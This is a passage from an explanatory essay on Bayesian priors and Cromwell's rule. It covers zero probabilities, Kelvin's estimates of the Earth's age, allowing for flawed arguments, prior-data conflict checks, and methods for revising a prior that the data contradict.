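Lindley concluded that a realistic Bayesian may work with a simplified model that contains some zero probabilities, provided they give the model as a whole a probability close to, but below, one and abandon it if unexpected data suggest that this probability was too high. His position therefore allows hard bounds in a working model. The physicists who kept the lower bound on the neutrino mass and tested their model separately without it did much the same.

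### Arguments for avoiding zeros

The main argument for the rule is that no data can raise a probability of zero. Lindley adds that this makes some disagreements permanent. If one scientist gives a hypothesis probability zero and another gives it 10%, no experiment can bring them to agree, whereas enough suitable data will if both start with a positive probability.

A Bayesian cannot detect a mistaken prior probability of zero by checking that their beliefs are internally consistent. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events they give a probability of 70% happen. Lindley cites Philip Dawid's proof that every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This includes the scientist who learns nothing from a run of 100 zeros, because the certainty is based on the scientist's own probabilities, which give such a run a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

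Scoring rules provide a second argument. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the stated probability and what happened. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) describes another rule, which Bruno de Finetti used. Its penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. The table gives both penalties for an event that happens.

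| Stated probability | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite |

If an event occurs after a forecaster gave it probability zero, the quadratic score penalizes the forecast hardly more than it would a forecast of one in a million. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty, which makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite however good the other forecasts were. The argument against assigning zero therefore depends on the choice of score. It also has little force for someone who sincerely gives an event probability zero, because they expect never to incur the penalty.

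The third argument is about betting. De Finetti showed that a person whose probabilities break the ordinary rules can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Giving a possible event probability zero doesn't expose anyone to a Dutch book. In 1955 the philosopher Abner Shimony and the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a stricter standard, now called strict coherence, which also forbids bets that can lose but never win. Suppose someone gives an event probability zero. A ticket that pays £1 if the event happens is worth nothing to them, so they should be willing to give one away, even though they could then lose £1 and can't gain anything. If there are finitely many outcomes and each has a positive probability, this can't happen with bets the person considers fair, because any possible loss has to be balanced by a possible gain.

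Someone who assigns an event zero probability could decline to give the ticket away, since they are indifferent between keeping it and giving it away. But their reason for declining would have to be that the event might happen, which is hard to reconcile with assigning it zero probability.

### Outcomes that are too numerous

Philosophers call a version of the rule regularity, the principle that every possible proposition should have positive probability. But when there are too many possible outcomes, they can't all have positive probability. At most ten separate outcomes can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so listing these groups in turn covers every outcome with positive probability. No list, even an infinite one, can contain every real number between 0 and 10, so almost all of them must have probability zero.

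One reply is to use infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Each point between 0 and 10 could then have an infinitesimal probability. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that even this fails. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, replies to his example, in which somebody flips a fair coin forever. Let x be the probability that every flip lands heads. For that to happen, the first flip must land heads, which has probability ½, and so must all the later ones. But the later flips are also an endless series of fair flips, so the probability that they all land heads should be x as well. Therefore:

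x = ½ × x

The only solution is zero, because half of an infinitesimal is smaller than the infinitesimal itself. Yet an endless run of heads is possible.

Howson thinks the argument fails. A defender of infinitesimals can deny that the series starting with the second flip has the same probability as the series starting with the first, and can accept a difference too small for any experiment to detect. But anyone who gives a single point on a spinner an infinitesimal probability has to say that the spinner very slightly favours some positions over others. To see why, imagine a set made up of a starting point on the circle and the points 1 radian round from it, 2 radians, 3 radians and so on forever. No two of these points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the set by 1 radian moves every point to the next one, which gives the original set without its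 starting point. If the spinner is fair, rotation shouldn't change the set's probability, so the starting point must have probability zero.

Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran have raised more general objections to infinitesimal probabilities. Hájek argues that however rich a scale of numbers is, one can describe a set of outcomes too large for each to receive a positive probability on that scale. Easwaran argued in 2014 that infinitesimals aren't needed. A probability model already specifies which outcomes are possible, so a possible outcome can be told apart from an impossible one even when both have probability zero.

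These objections defeat regularity as a rule about every single possibility, but they barely affect the version a statistician needs. Nobody will ever observe an endless run of heads, and any finite run has a positive probability. Measurements locate a continuous quantity only within an interval, so the workable rule for such a quantity is Lindley's alternative, that no open set should have probability zero. His other version, that the density should never be zero, is slightly stricter than learning requires, because a density that is zero only at a single point does no harm.

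### What makes an outcome feasible?

"Feasible" can mean that logic allows an outcome, that the laws of nature allow it, or that it is possible for all the reasoner knows. The first sense is broad enough to include a perpetual motion machine. The second is narrower, but people can only apply what they believe the laws of nature to be, since no one has a complete and certain list of them.

In the third sense, feasibility depends on a person's evidence. Someone may have to keep a physically impossible outcome open, just as someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π should keep all ten digits open. In this sense, Cromwell's rule is advice not to claim more knowledge than one has, and the difficult part is judging how well the reasons for a bound support it. There are four main kinds of reason for a bound.

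| Kind of bound | What it rests on | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The meaning of a term, or arithmetic | A benchmark score can't exceed 100% | No measurement, although someone may have applied the definition to the wrong thing |
| Physical | A law of nature, with assumptions about how it applies | Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit | Evidence against the law or, more often, against one of the assumptions |
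| Practical | Current money, equipment or methods | The largest training run that power supplies will allow by 2030 | Investment, a new method, or somebody exceeding it |
| Expected | A trend, a forecast or a sense of what is plausible | Time horizons will level off at about four hours | One reliable measurement beyond it |

A definitional bound can safely be hard, because no possible observation lies beyond it. If a program reports a score of 104%, the program is wrong. An expected bound should never be hard, since the person who set it would usually admit that it could fail. Much the same is true of practical bounds, which people also work to remove.

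Many bounds combine two kinds. For example, the minimum age a fossil sets for a group follows by definition only if the fossil belongs to that group, so the bound is only as certain as that classification. Physical bounds have the same weakness, and they are the hardest to judge because a person impressed by the law can easily forget a doubtful assumption needed to apply it to the case.

### Kelvin's limits on the age of the Earth

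The most famous failure of this kind is the physicist William Thomson's estimate of the age of the Earth. Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed that the Earth began as molten rock, solidified, and has been cooling ever since. Miners knew that the ground gets hotter with depth, by about 1 °F for every 50 feet, or 36 °C per kilometre. In a solid body that cools from the outside, this gradient becomes gentler as the cold outer layer thickens, so its present value shows how long the cooling has lasted. The theory of heat conduction gives:

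age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

T is the difference between the initial temperature and the surface temperature, G is the gradient near the surface, and κ (kappa) measures how quickly heat spreads through rock.

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin assumed that rock melts at 7,000 °F, which gave the Earth an age of 98 million years. A temperature of 10,000 °F, which he called extremely high, gave 200 million. Because physicists were "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures, he widened the range, saying "with much probability" that the Earth solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago.

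Over the next 35 years, Kelvin's range became far narrower. Laboratory experiments showed that a typical basalt is thoroughly liquid at 1,200 °C, less than a third of the 3,871 °C (7,000 °F) he had assumed. Since the estimated age depends on the square of the temperature, this correction alone would have reduced it to less than 10 million years, but rock melts at higher temperatures under pressure, which raised the estimate again. The geologist Clarence King arrived at 24 million years. Kelvin largely agreed in his 1897 address, *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, where he judged that the Earth solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, and probably much nearer 20.

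The modern value is about 4.5 billion years, which is 11 times the upper limit of 1862 and more than 100 times the upper limit of 1897. Better data had narrowed the range and moved its upper limit further from the truth, much as the posterior in the first section concentrated more and more tightly near 10 when the true value was 12.

Kelvin's error was in his equation, not his measurements. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), repeating his calculation with today's best figures still gives an age between 24 and 96 million years. His formula can't produce 4.5 billion years unless the temperature gradient is only about 5 °C per kilometre. A prior on the temperature of melting rock or on how well it conducts heat, however wide, would not have corrected the equation.

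John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, found that error in 1894 and published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and had the same properties throughout, so that heat could leave the interior only by slow conduction. Perry proposed that heat moves much more easily deep inside, for example because the interior is partly fluid and circulates. Hot material would then keep replacing what had cooled, and the temperature gradient near the surface would stay steep for far longer. With a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick and a well-mixed fluid below it, the observed gradient is consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

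Kelvin answered only part of this. In his reply, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* in Scientific American, he wrote that Perry's case rested chiefly on the assumption that rock conducts heat better when hot, and that new measurements didn't support it. He also rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as rigid as steel. Perry pointed out that a material can be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years. Kelvin knew of such a material, since he liked to demonstrate how bullets sink through solid shoemaker's wax over a year.

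According to American Scientist, adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model would have left his estimate almost unchanged, although many accounts wrongly blame his error on his ignorance of radioactivity. Radioactive decay supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but its sources are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction could bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres, which contain about 5% of the mantle's volume. Radioactivity mattered because it later gave geologists a way to date rocks directly.

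Kelvin didn't argue in Bayesian terms. He stated no prior and put no numbers on phrases such as "with much probability". His statements also varied in strength. In 1897, he concluded from the slowing of the Earth's rotation that the Earth was "probably" not solid 1 billion years ago and "certainly" not solid 5 billion years ago. The modern estimate of the Earth's age falls between the two, so the limit he called certain still holds.

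Even so, Kelvin used the weaker limits to dismiss other people's evidence. In the 1897 address he wrote that the loss of underground heat was enough to rule out theories in geology and biology that required even a few thousand million years. Geikie (1902), a geology textbook, put the interval since the earliest life at probably not much less than 100 million years. That figure is within Kelvin's 1862 range but is two and a half times the maximum he gave in 1897. Geologists disagreed, and Kelvin could cite one who allowed less than 17 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. But Geikie's evidence could not have persuaded a physicist who had turned the range of 20 to 40 million years into a hard prior. Modern dating would have left that physicist with a posterior concentrated just below 40 million years.

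### Allowing for a flawed argument

Kelvin's limits were sound if his model of the Earth was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for removing that "if". Let X be an outcome that an argument makes very improbable, and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report supplies only the P(X | A) in this formula. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report instead calls the catastrophe impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) is still one in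 a million.

Allowing for a flaw in an argument could lower a probability estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. When a risk is estimated at 10%, a small chance of a flaw hardly changes the estimate.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. The probability that the whole argument is sound is:

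P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

Kelvin's theory, the conservation of energy and the conduction of heat, was correct, and so was his calculation. His model failed because it treated the Earth as a rigid and uniform solid. Suppose a cautious physicist of the time had given the theory a 99.9% probability of being correct, the model 90% and the calculation 99%. The product of these probabilities is 89%, which leaves an 11% chance of a flaw. The numbers are only illustrations, but Kelvin's own admission of ignorance about hot rock would have justified some doubt about the model.

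The physicist also has to say what ages are plausible if the argument is flawed. One choice is to spread that 11% evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 million to 10 billion years, which places about 47% of it above 400 million. The other 89% stays inside Kelvin's range of 1862. The probability of an age above 400 million years is then:

0 × 0.89 + 0.47 × 0.11 ≈ 5%

The claimed physical limit is now a soft bound. If new evidence were 100 times as probable under an age above 400 million years as under a lower one, the probability of the higher age would rise from 5% to about 84%. A reliable radiometric date of 4.5 billion years would leave almost no doubt that the age is above 400 million years, and would also reduce the probability that Kelvin's argument was sound to almost zero. The combined prior still has a hard bound at 10 billion years, but the physicist could remove it by giving the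 wider component a tail.

The formula also shows that assigning a positive probability can be as overconfident as assigning zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure technically satisfies Cromwell's rule because it isn't zero. But if the argument behind it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is even one in a billion, the total is about 10⁻¹², and the 10⁻⁴⁰ adds almost nothing to it.

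A second, independent argument for the same bound makes it less likely that every argument for it is flawed. Kelvin had a second argument, having calculated that gravitational energy could keep the Sun shining for no more than about 100 million years. If each argument had an independent 11% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1.2%. Yet both were flawed, because the calculation for the Sun left out nuclear fusion and the one for the Earth left out the movement of material inside it. The two calculations agreed by coincidence, but their agreement strengthened Kelvin's confidence.

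### What it costs to leave room

Probability reserved for outcomes beyond a bound is wasted if the bound is right, but the waste is usually small. A 5% reserve raises the logarithmic penalty for an outcome inside the bound by about 0.05 and lowers the penalty for an outcome beyond it from infinity to roughly 3. The more serious danger is that faulty data will shift probability beyond the bound, as with negative neutrino masses. When a definition excludes the values beyond the bound, reserving probability for them carries this risk and has no benefit.

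The effect on averages can be much larger. Suppose a quantity has a uniform prior from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5. If the forecaster moves 1% of the probability above 10 and spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale up to a million, the mean rises to about 870. If this reserve extends to a billion instead, the mean is about 540,000. The median is 5.05 in both cases, so the forecaster's view of the typical outcome has hardly changed. The mean now depends almost entirely on the reserve's upper limit, which the forecaster has probably considered less carefully than any other number in the prior.

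This matters when people make decisions by multiplying probabilities by stakes. Ord and colleagues think that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, which is 1,000 deaths in expectation, deserves attention. But if someone can always claim a larger disaster, even a minute reserve could justify any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings of AI catastrophe seriously, discusses it as an objection and replies that the claimed probabilities of such a catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply is reasonable where the probabilities have independent support, but it doesn't help if a probability comes only from a reserve that someone added to avoid a zero. A decision that depends on such a reserve needs a direct estimate of the extreme outcome's probability.

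Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how large the reserve should be. Lindley suggested one in a million for the possibility that the moon is made of cheese, while the default in a program for dating species is 2.5% beyond each limit. Good data can quickly overcome a very small reserve, so its size matters most when a forecast must be useful before the data arrive.

Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty is lowest when the probability reserved for values outside the bound equals the frequency with which similar bounds fail. If 1 in 100 fail, a 1% reserve has an average penalty of 0.056. A reserve of one in a million, which is 10,000 times too small, raises the penalty to 0.138. A 10% reserve raises it nearly as much, to 0.127, although it is only ten times too large.

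Finding that frequency requires deciding which bounds are similar, and the available error rates vary widely. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. Most such errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the reserve can be smaller than the error rate. But these figures come from peer-reviewed research. A ceiling that rests only on one forecaster's expectation has had no such review, and a reserve of one in a million beyond it would be very hard to justify.

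## What can be done when data contradict the prior

Giving values beyond a bound some prior probability works only if the analyst does it before the data arrive. If the prior rules out values above 10 and the measurements average 12, further conditioning will only concentrate the posterior near 10. The analyst can still replace the prior. Scientists often do this, but Bayes' theorem has no rule for when to replace a prior or what to replace it with, and statisticians disagree about whether the step is Bayesian.

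### Detecting the conflict

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a model by comparing the real data with the model's prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible data set before anyone sees the real one. An analyst can simulate this distribution by repeatedly drawing a value of θ from the prior and then drawing data from the likelihood at that value. If the real data lie far in the tail, some part of the model is probably wrong.

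In the 0-to-10 example, the mean of 16 measurements has a standard error of 1. It would reach 12 or more 2.3% of the time if θ were exactly 10, 0.13% of the time if θ were 9, and 0.003% if θ were 8. Averaging over the uniform prior, with Z a standard normal variable, gives:

P(mean ≥ 12) = (1/10) × ∫₀¹⁰ P(Z ≥ 12 − θ) dθ ≈ 0.085%

The analyst therefore assigned a probability of about 1 in 1,200 to a result this high. That isn't the probability that the prior is right. It is low partly because the prior makes any value close to 10 unlikely, and a true value of 9.9 with an unlucky sample could still explain the data. After 64 measurements with the same mean, an unlucky sample is no longer a plausible explanation, because even a true value of 10 would produce a mean of 12 or more only 0.003% of the time. Averaged over the prior, the probability is about 4 in 10 million.

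Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov adapted Box's method in 2006 to test the prior specifically. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) describes how they apply it to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, which here is the sample mean. They then calculate the total probability of all means whose predictive density is no higher than the observed mean's. This includes means of −2 or less as well as 12 or more, so the figure doubles to 0.17%.

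According to *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019), this tail probability converges, as data accumulate, to the prior probability of all values whose prior density is no higher than the true value's. That limit is zero when the true value lies beyond a hard bound, so enough data will expose the conflict if the likelihood is sound. A uniform prior on proportions that covers every logically possible combination has a tail probability of 1 whatever the data, as *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows, so a bound that follows from a definition can't fail this test.

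The check also detects soft priors that conflict with the data. Under the normal prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, a sample mean of 12 or more had a probability of only about 4 in 10 million, although the posterior showed no sign of the conflict.

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) describes the usual practice of checking the model of the measurements first, and the prior only if that model passes. In the example, individual readings should scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of about 4 whatever θ is, so a very different scatter would cast doubt on the likelihood. But an instrument that adds 3 to every reading would pass this check and still shift the mean. The analyst would find a conflict without knowing whether the ceiling or the instrument was wrong. Cosmologists who get a negative estimate of neutrino mass have the same difficulty.

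### Is rejecting a prior Bayesian?

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) distinguish the working statistician from an idealized "Bayesian agent", which software now approximates. The agent has a fixed set of hypotheses and learns only by conditioning, so it never assigns probability to anything outside the prior's support. The statistician doesn't believe that the set contains the exact truth, and has to test the agent's conclusions by means other than conditioning.

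Gelman and Shalizi prefer to simulate new data from the posterior instead of the prior. After 16 measurements in the example, the simulated mean would be 12 or more with probability 1.1%. This is less striking than the 0.085% obtained by simulating from the prior, because the posterior has already moved as close to 12 as the ceiling allows. Some statisticians complain that posterior checks have too little power to detect faults. Gelman and Shalizi reply that everyone in that dispute accepts the use of tail probabilities because they can discredit a model even when nobody has an alternative. Physicists knew by 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, partly from anomalies in Mercury's orbit, before they had relativity to replace it.

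The choice of statistic also matters. For the meter that shows 10 for anything higher, a check on the mean doesn't reveal the fault, but a check on repeated values would, since about 11 of the 16 readings would be exactly 10.

Gelman removed a hard bound this way in one of his own studies. He and Gary King wanted to know how redrawing electoral districts affected partisan bias in US state legislatures. They began with the standard model, which plots bias after an election against bias before it and draws parallel lines for states with and without new districts. This fixed the difference between the slopes at zero, and no data could change it. A graph showed that the line for states without new districts was much steeper. When they let the slopes differ, they found that redistricting mainly reduced bias rather than favouring either party.

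Other Bayesians think the mistake was starting with too few models. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who argued that anyone willing to consider models outside the current set should add them and compute a posterior over the larger set. In his view, tests that reject a model without an alternative do not belong in Bayesian inference. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be correct, and that a prior covering all the models compatible with existing knowledge would be impossible to work with.

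Each side is right about a different kind of bound. Schervish's advice is easy to follow when the bound is a ceiling on one number, because the prior can give a small probability to values above it. The advice would not have helped Kelvin, whose error was in an equation. He would have needed a prior over the ways heat could move through the Earth.

The larger prior also shows that a small tail probability can overstate the case against the bound. The tail probability is 0.085%, but a prior that spreads 1% of its probability over 10 to 20 gives only a 30% posterior probability to values above 10 after 16 measurements. The tail probability takes no account of how implausible the alternatives were, so a small one is a good reason to look for a fault but a poor measure of how probable the fault is.

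### Using the data twice

Suppose the analyst sees the mean of 12, replaces the prior with a uniform one from 0 to 20, and updates on the same 16 measurements. An obvious objection is that this uses the data twice, first to help choose the prior and then in the likelihood.

How much harm it does to revise the prior after seeing the data depends on the new prior. If the analyst made it a normal distribution centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 1, matching the data, the data would be counted twice, and the posterior's standard deviation would fall to 0.71, as if there had been 32 measurements. The uniform prior from 0 to 20 gives a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, the same answer as if the analyst had chosen it beforehand. But it puts half the prior probability above 10, so the posterior probability above 10 is 97.7%, compared with 30% under the 1% reserve. This kind of revision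 affects the estimate of θ fairly little, but the conclusion about the old ceiling depends heavily on a prior probability chosen after seeing the data.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) offers two answers. The first is that changing a prior because of the data needs no more justification than changing a likelihood, which statisticians do whenever a model fits badly. This is fair, but it still counts the data twice. The second and better answer is to prepare a hierarchy of increasingly weak priors before seeing the data, then move up it until the conflict disappears. The data then determine only which of the prepared priors is used.

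A third option is to collect more data. If the analyst uses the first 16 measurements to reject the ceiling and the next 48 to estimate θ, the standard deviation is 0.58, rather than the 0.50 from using all 64. This loss of precision is minor when measurements are easy to collect, but cosmologists have only one early universe to observe.

Sometimes it is best to keep a prior that the data contradict, because the data will outweigh it anyway. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* allows this only when the data will outweigh the prior. A hard bound can never meet this condition, because no amount of data can move the posterior past it.

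### Evidence that is doubtful or impossible

Several formal repairs try to bring the change of prior under a rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule might seem to be one, since it loosens conditioning by letting the evidence itself be uncertain:

new P(A) = P(A | E₁) × q₁ + P(A | E₂) × q₂ + …

Each E is something the person may have observed, and each q is the probability they now give it. Suppose that after one roll, the listener gives a four-sided die 60% and a six-sided die 40%. The room is noisy, so the listener thinks the next call was a 5 with 90% probability and a 4 with 10%. A definite 5 would rule out the four-sided die and a definite 4 would raise it to 69%, so Jeffrey's rule gives it 10% of 69%, or about 7%. The twenty-sided die started at zero and would stay there after either call, so its weighted average is also zero. Jeffrey's rule can keep doubtful evidence from lowering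 a probability to zero, but it can't raise a probability that is already zero.

Another approach deals with evidence that had probability zero, for which ordinary conditioning gives no posterior. Karl Popper treated the conditional probability P(A | B) as basic instead of calculating it by dividing by P(B), so Popper functions can give it a value even when P(B) is zero. A lexicographic system gets a similar result from an ordered list of distributions. The person uses the first distribution until something happens that had probability zero under it, then moves to the next one that gives that event a positive probability. If the listener's fallback gives equal probability to dice with 8, 12 and 20 sides, a call of "13" leaves only the 20-sided die.

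Neither device helps the analyst with the ceiling. Normal errors can produce any reading, so a mean that rounds to 12.0 had a nonzero probability under the original prior, about 0.02%. The fallback therefore never comes into use, and the proof that a zero prior probability stays zero still applies. The analyst could have used the fallback only if such a mean had been impossible, for example because the instrument's error never exceeded 1.

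In Ortoleva's (2012) model, from *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, people depart from Bayes' rule when the news had a probability below some threshold, not only when it was impossible. They then go back to a prior over priors, update it, and adopt whichever prior is now most probable. Suppose the analyst had given 99% to the uniform prior from 0 to 10 and 1% to one from 0 to 20, with a threshold of 0.1%. A mean of 12.0 after 16 measurements has a probability below the threshold, but the wider prior's probability rises only to 18%, so the analyst keeps the narrow one. If the mean is still 12.0 after 64 measurements, the wider prior's probability rises to over 99%, and the analyst switches.

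This resembles what statisticians do in practice, and it can move an estimate past a hard bound. But it does so because the analyst had a wider prior ready. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since reporting the mean to more decimal places makes every result less probable.

### A reserve for "none of these"

A catch-all hypothesis is simply the claim that none of the stated hypotheses is true, so it covers the alternatives nobody has listed. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including one in 1970, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) recount in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, but he advised against giving it a numerical prior.

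The likelihood of the catch-all is harder to set. Updating requires the probability of the data if the catch-all is true, and "something else" does not specify one. In the 0-to-10 example, the analyst could say that θ lies above 10, but the answer would depend on how far above 10 the reserve extends. The table starts with a reserve of 1% and a sample mean of 12.

| Range of the 1% reserve | Probability of a value above 10, 16 measurements | Probability of a value above 10, 64 measurements |
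|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 30% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 100 | 4.6% | 97% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 76% |

In the last row, a sample mean two standard errors above the ceiling lowers the probability of a value above the ceiling. The reserve is spread so widely, and gives so little probability to values near 12, that even the poorly fitting ceiling predicts the data better. More measurements eventually correct this, but more are needed when the catch-all is vaguer. Gelman and Shalizi add that the choice of catch-all is not a mere technicality, because its likelihood can change the posterior substantially.

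Cotra's "none of these" option in Bio Anchors is also a catch-all. She assumes that it rules out transformative AI this century, which gives it a definite prediction but means it no longer represents everything she might have overlooked.

New theories can also use up the reserve. John Earman, a philosopher of science, described them as "shaven off" from the catch-all, and worried that later ones would start with very little probability. If the reserve begins at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth starts at about 0.3%.

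### Adding a hypothesis afterwards

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both problems by leaving the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknowns. Their example is a food inspector who assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in a dirty one. All five dishes she orders test positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is dirty, so a dirty kitchen becomes over three million times as probable as a clean one. But five positives were very unlikely even in a dirty kitchen, so she begins to suspect that her test strips were contaminated.

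Contaminated strips would make five positives certain. The inspector takes the contamination hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior after seeing the results, and then updates on those same results. With equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. She doesn't need values for the unknowns, because they cancel when she compares two stated hypotheses. But she can calculate the probability of each hypothesis only on the assumption that one of the three stated hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation in order to stay open to new theories.

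The result in this example depends heavily on the equal priors. If only one batch of strips in 10,000 is contaminated and the other two hypotheses share the remaining prior probability equally, contamination has a posterior probability of 38%, and a dirty kitchen is still more probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information to set such priors, and they also use this suggestion to answer the objection that the prior is being fitted to the data.

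Open-minded Bayesianism lets the analyst add the hypothesis that θ lies between 10 and 20. After 16 measurements, the data favour this hypothesis over the old range by a factor of about 43. The result is the same as if the analyst had widened the prior at the start, except that it is conditional on θ being between 0 and 20.

With this freedom, the proposal loses the standard Bayesian guarantee of eventually predicting as well as the true hypothesis, as Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. This could happen because somebody can always invent another false hypothesis that fits all the data so far. They offer a forward-looking version that restores a form of the guarantee. A strict way to look forward is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data already seen, which would also end the double use of data. The inspector would then have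 to test a sixth dish with fresh strips.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones should all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the analyst gives 30% to values above 10, every range below 10 keeps 70% of its former probability.

The theory covers outcomes that people had thought of but considered impossible, as well as outcomes nobody had conceived. One of its examples is from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever, a link the doctors had not believed possible. A value above a hard bound is also usually something thought of but considered impossible, since the analyst knows that there are numbers above 10. Schipper (2025), in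 *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event probability zero would bet everything against it, while someone who has never thought of it has no view either way.

Reverse Bayesianism lets a zero probability become positive, but it doesn't determine the new probability. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a prior comes from either. That is true, but the new probability is the number the analyst most needs.

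Preserving the ratios between the old probabilities is right when only the bound was wrong. If the ceiling at 10 is softened and the prior ratios below it are kept, the posterior odds between 8 and 9 don't change, because the likelihood is the same under both priors. Schipper doubts that people should always keep the old ratios after learning that the basis for their prior was defective. He proposes that they hold several priors, extend each one to the new possibilities, and adopt whichever is then most probable, even if it extends a prior they had not chosen before.

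Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age supports Schipper's doubt. A physicist who accepted Perry's argument in 1895 had to add ages above 400 million years to the range and also recalculate the odds between 20 million and 200 million years, because those odds came from the same formula for a rigid, uniform Earth.
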